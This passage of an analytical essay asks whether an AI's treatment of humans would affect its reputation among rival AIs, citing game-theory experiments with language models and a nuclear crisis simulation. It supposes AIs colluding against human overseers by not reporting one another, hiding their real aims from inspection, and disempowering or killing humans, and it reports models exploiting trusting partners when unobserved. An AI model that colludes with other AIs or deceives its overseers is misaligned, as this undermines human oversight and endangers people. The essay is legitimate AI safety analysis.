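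Researchers study a simple form of this in open-source games, in which each player is a program that reads the other's code before acting. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models learned to write programs that analysed an opponent's code and adapted to it. Reading code is not always so useful, however. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. A large AI would presumably be far harder to read than those programs.

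Inspection would also be risky, because an AI that let a rival inspect its mind could reveal weaknesses, and a more advanced rival might display a harmless-looking mind while hiding its real aims. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends the theory to cases in which programs have only partial information about one another. If an AI could see only part of a rival's mind, the rival's record would still be somewhat useful.

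Even if a rival could fully inspect an AI, the AI's treatment of humans might still matter. The rival would see from the AI's plans how it meant to treat anyone who couldn't resist, and the rival might one day be in that position.

### What the evidence on states implies

Governments' reputations carry over best between similar situations. An AI's dealings with humans would differ from its dealings with another AI in the balance of power, the kind of opponent and probably the issue. If AIs reason as governments do, they should therefore learn little from how an AI treats humans about how it would treat them. The experiment on China's record with Vietnam did find that a reputation formed with a weak opponent carried over to a strong one, but the two disputes were similar. This suggests that a rival AI would learn most from conduct toward humans that resembled the treatment it wanted for itself.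 For example, it would learn more from an AI that kept an agreement with humans over land or electricity after they lost the power to enforce it than from one that merely left humans alone.

In Mercer's theory, observers attribute an act to character mainly when they dislike it. If AIs do the same, killing humans would affect an AI's reputation more than sparing them would, but only among rivals that dislike the killing. A rival that didn't care about people might still object to another AI taking humans' factories and power stations.

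A rival AI might also excuse an AI's attack on humans as a response to fear, since humans can switch an AI off or build a competitor to it. The rival would learn more about the AI from cruelty to people who could no longer threaten it. It would learn less from any mistreatment if most AIs in that position would do the same.

Between equal states, fear of retaliation makes character matter less. The same is true of AIs only if they can deter each other. If one AI could disable another in a single surprise attack, fear would restrain the first AI less and its character would matter more. How relevant its treatment of humans is to other AIs therefore depends partly on whether attack or defence turns out to be easier between AIs, which nobody knows.

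European governments mostly set aside one another's colonial violence, whose victims fell outside the rules those governments applied to each other. AIs could set aside violence against humans in the same way, as people already do with animals. Australia, for example, took Japan to the International Court of Justice over whaling while the two countries were becoming closer security partners. If AIs came to see humans as humans see whales, a rival AI might disapprove of how another AI treated humans without expecting to be treated the same way.

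Current models don't seem to class humans as outsiders by default. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, split 64 language-model agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. The agents favoured members of their own group. When the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism disappeared. It returned when agents doubted that they were dealing with humans, a doubt the researchers could create by planting false beliefs in an agent's profile or memory.

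Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a norm that protects people but is easy to switch off. If later AIs kept the norm, they might dislike seeing another AI break it. The study did not test this, since its agents only gave out points and never judged another agent for how it had treated humans.

AIs might even think better of an AI that betrayed humans. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* considers agents that could report each other to their human overseers. Each is tempted to report, and when neither does, they cooperate at the humans' expense. An AI that kept quiet would be showing loyalty to its fellow AI, much as China showed its usefulness to Stalin by fighting the Americans in Korea. Treating humans well could then hurt an AI's reputation among other AIs, the opposite of what Turchin hopes.

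The comparison with states most favours the argument when the observer expects to fall behind. A great power usually declines over decades, but a new model can overtake an AI within months. An AI that expected this would want to know how the new model treated those who couldn't retaliate, and humans might be the only example so far. An AI that planned to build a stronger successor would have the same worry about that successor.

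Chakrabarti suggests that sparing humans could help establish a norm that created beings don't eliminate their creators. An AI might one day want that norm to protect it from distant agents it had made, because the speed of light would limit its control over them. But as with rising states, wanting to look benign would restrain an AI only while others could still punish it. Humans would be safest while several AIs were closely matched and none knew which would win. Once one AI had defeated some of the others, the remaining rivals could learn more from how it treated the defeated AIs than from how it treated humans.

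### What would carry the reputation

Among states, reputations seem to attach to both leaders and countries. If an AI treated humans badly, a rival AI could hold that against the running copy that did it, the model behind that copy, later models from the same developer, or the developer.

Copies of a model share weights, the numbers set during training that largely determine how the model behaves. If one copy cheated people, a rival AI would have good reason to expect another copy to do the same under the same instructions. One official's conduct is weaker evidence of how a colleague would behave. But copies can have different instructions and memories, so the rival would have to work out whether the cheating came from the weights or from that copy's instructions or memories.

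A new model from the same developer is more like a new government. It may have much of its predecessor's training data and many of the same people in charge, or the developer may have retrained it to remove the old fault. If the developer ordered the mistreatment, a rival should worry about that developer's next model. If the AI acted against its developer's wishes, the developer's other models might be no more dangerous than anyone else's, unless they shared the training flaw that caused the mistreatment.

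The answer also affects whether an AI would bother to protect its reputation. A model that expects its developer to replace it next year is like the chain store in its last town, with no later rivals to impress, unless it cares what happens to its successor. The open letters mostly assume an AI that keeps the same goals for a very long time. Such an AI would have more reason than any government to build a good reputation, since no election or coup would pass the benefits to someone else.

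### Changing minds and explaining conduct

However, an AI's goals might change. Rosato's objection about changing leaders and plans applies more strongly to AIs, because engineers can retrain an AI or edit its memory, and an advanced AI might alter itself. A rival that relied on an AI's record would have to check that the AI had not been altered since.

An AI might also be able to redesign itself to be perfectly honest with other AIs while remaining ruthless toward humans, a change that a human leader can't choose to make toward equals and everyone else. If it could show other AIs the result, they could rely on its promises whatever it had done to humans. If so, one trait could be less likely to govern both kinds of conduct in AIs than in states.

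Mercer's theory assumes that observers explain behavior as humans do, which AIs might not. Language models do seem to have picked up some human habits of explanation from human writing. According to *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026), language-model agents tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other agents' failures on character, as people do. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) found that models' explanations of outcomes also depend on the identity of the person being judged. Future AIs with the same habits might be quick to see bad character in an AI that harmed humans. Neither finding shows whether models are more likely to attribute an act to circumstances when they welcome it, as Mercer's theory requires. Developers, or the AIs themselves, would also have reason to get rid of a habit that led to bad predictions.

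### Experiments with language models

Language models use a stranger's record with others when deciding whether to cooperate. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small models play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Before choosing, a model saw the stranger's reputation score, from −5 to 5, and a short history of cooperation and cheating consistent with that score.

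Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones. For ordinary chat models, the gap was 37 points. When the researchers told the models that future opponents would see their choice, cooperation rose by about 12 points among reasoning models and 4 among chat models.

In private, the reasoning models sometimes cheated strangers who had a perfect score more often than those who had a score of 4. Jung and colleagues think this may be a tendency to exploit the most trustworthy partners when nobody is watching. If so, other AIs might trust an AI with a spotless record of kindness to humans but also try to exploit it.

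*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selfish agents would help those who had helped others. In its donation game, one agent decides whether to give up *c* to provide another agent with a larger benefit *b*. The two never meet again, but in the next round the donor becomes a recipient and a different agent decides whether to help. If agents refuse to help anyone with a reputation for refusing, an agent that refuses saves *c* now and loses *b* a round later. Let γ be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Helping can then be worthwhile if γ*b* is at least *c*. With invented values of 1 for *c* and 4 for *b*, γ must be at least 0.25.

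This works only if others hear about the refusal and the game has no known last round. In the main experiment, γ was 0.99 and the game had no fixed end. The study compared games in which agents couldn't communicate to games in which recipients could tell everyone how the donor had behaved.

| Model in the donation game | Share of donors who helped, without gossip | Share who helped, with gossip |
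|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini (chat) | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (chat) | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick (chat) | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 (reasoning) | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 0% | 98% |

Gossip made a large difference to every model. The agents also gradually stopped helping an agent that always refused to help. But when the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip. This is bad news for humans if more capable AIs reason in the same way, because an AI that expects to dominate soon also expects its reputation to stop mattering.

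The donation game can't show whether an AI's reputation would carry over from its dealings with humans to its dealings with other AIs. Every agent plays both roles in the same game, so how a donor treated one recipient is obviously relevant to the next. The agents are also equals. A recipient who is refused help will soon be a donor, able to give or withhold help itself, whereas humans might have nothing a powerful AI wanted.

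Glass's game comes closer, because the recipient has no power. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum of 60 equally or keeps everything. Each player is a short written strategy. The dictator's decision can depend on the recipient's strategy, and a language model works out which choice the dictator's strategy implies. One strategy, Chivalry, treats every other player as that player would treat someone who always shares, so it punishes players who would exploit the harmless. The case for sparing humans depends on rival AIs doing the same.

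Glass calculates when this punishment is enough to deter exploitation. Players value a sum *v* at ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit matters less than the last. A dictator who keeps all 60 instead of splitting it evenly gains ln 61 − ln 31, or about 0.68. A recipient who gets nothing instead of 30 loses ln 31, or about 3.43. Exploiting harmless players is therefore worthwhile only if they outnumber players who follow Chivalry by more than about five to one. By the same reasoning, rival AIs could protect humans if an AI would lose more without the rivals' cooperation than it could gain by exploiting humans. That condition would be hard to meet if the AI could take the whole Earth and its rivals had little to offer.

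Chivalry, which protects the harmless, came third among nine strategies in the tournament. The winner, Mirror, shared with exactly those players that would share with it, regardless of how they treated anyone else. The runner-up refused to share with players that were generous to exploiters, so it punished harmless players too. The runner-up and Chivalry took everything from each other. A different mix of opponents could have changed the ranking. The tournament compared strategies written in advance, so it can't show how often AIs would choose Chivalry for themselves.

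In a larger simulation, models judged each other's credibility in war. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player crises. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose their actual moves. They also assessed the opponent and predicted its next move.

The models often reasoned as Schelling thought governments should. In a game between two copies of Claude, one chose to escalate because otherwise "every rival worldwide" would see that sustained pressure could defeat it. In another game, the model playing a declining power raised the concern that regional and global powers were watching. Models can therefore produce arguments about transfer, but such arguments are common in the human writing they learned from, and some of the scenarios told them that backing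 down risked losing allies. Because each game had only two players, the results don't show that any observer would have drawn the conclusion the models predicted.

Reputations did affect how the models played against each other, and some were misleading. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four, and its opponents learned that they could safely pressure it. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight. On the final turn of one of these, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces because its actions had kept falling short of its threats. GPT-5.2 instead chose a wide campaign of nuclear strikes, which one of the simulation's random accidents then turned into all-out nuclear war.

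Gemini gave too much weight to the record and too little to the deadline. Western officials did the opposite during the Berlin crises, when they discounted years of Soviet bluffing. The game also gives any AI a reason to be cautious about trusting another because of its restraint toward humans, since a model with the same weights behaved very differently when time was running out.

The simulation reveals less about trustworthiness toward the weak, since both players commanded nuclear superpowers. The nearest equivalent to treatment of the weak is how they treated civilians. Gemini threatened to attack its opponent's cities in one game, while GPT-5.2 tried to confine its nuclear strikes to military targets. But the models rated each other's credibility only on whether a player did what it had announced and pursued its stated goals, so a player could get a high rating regardless of how it treated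 civilians.
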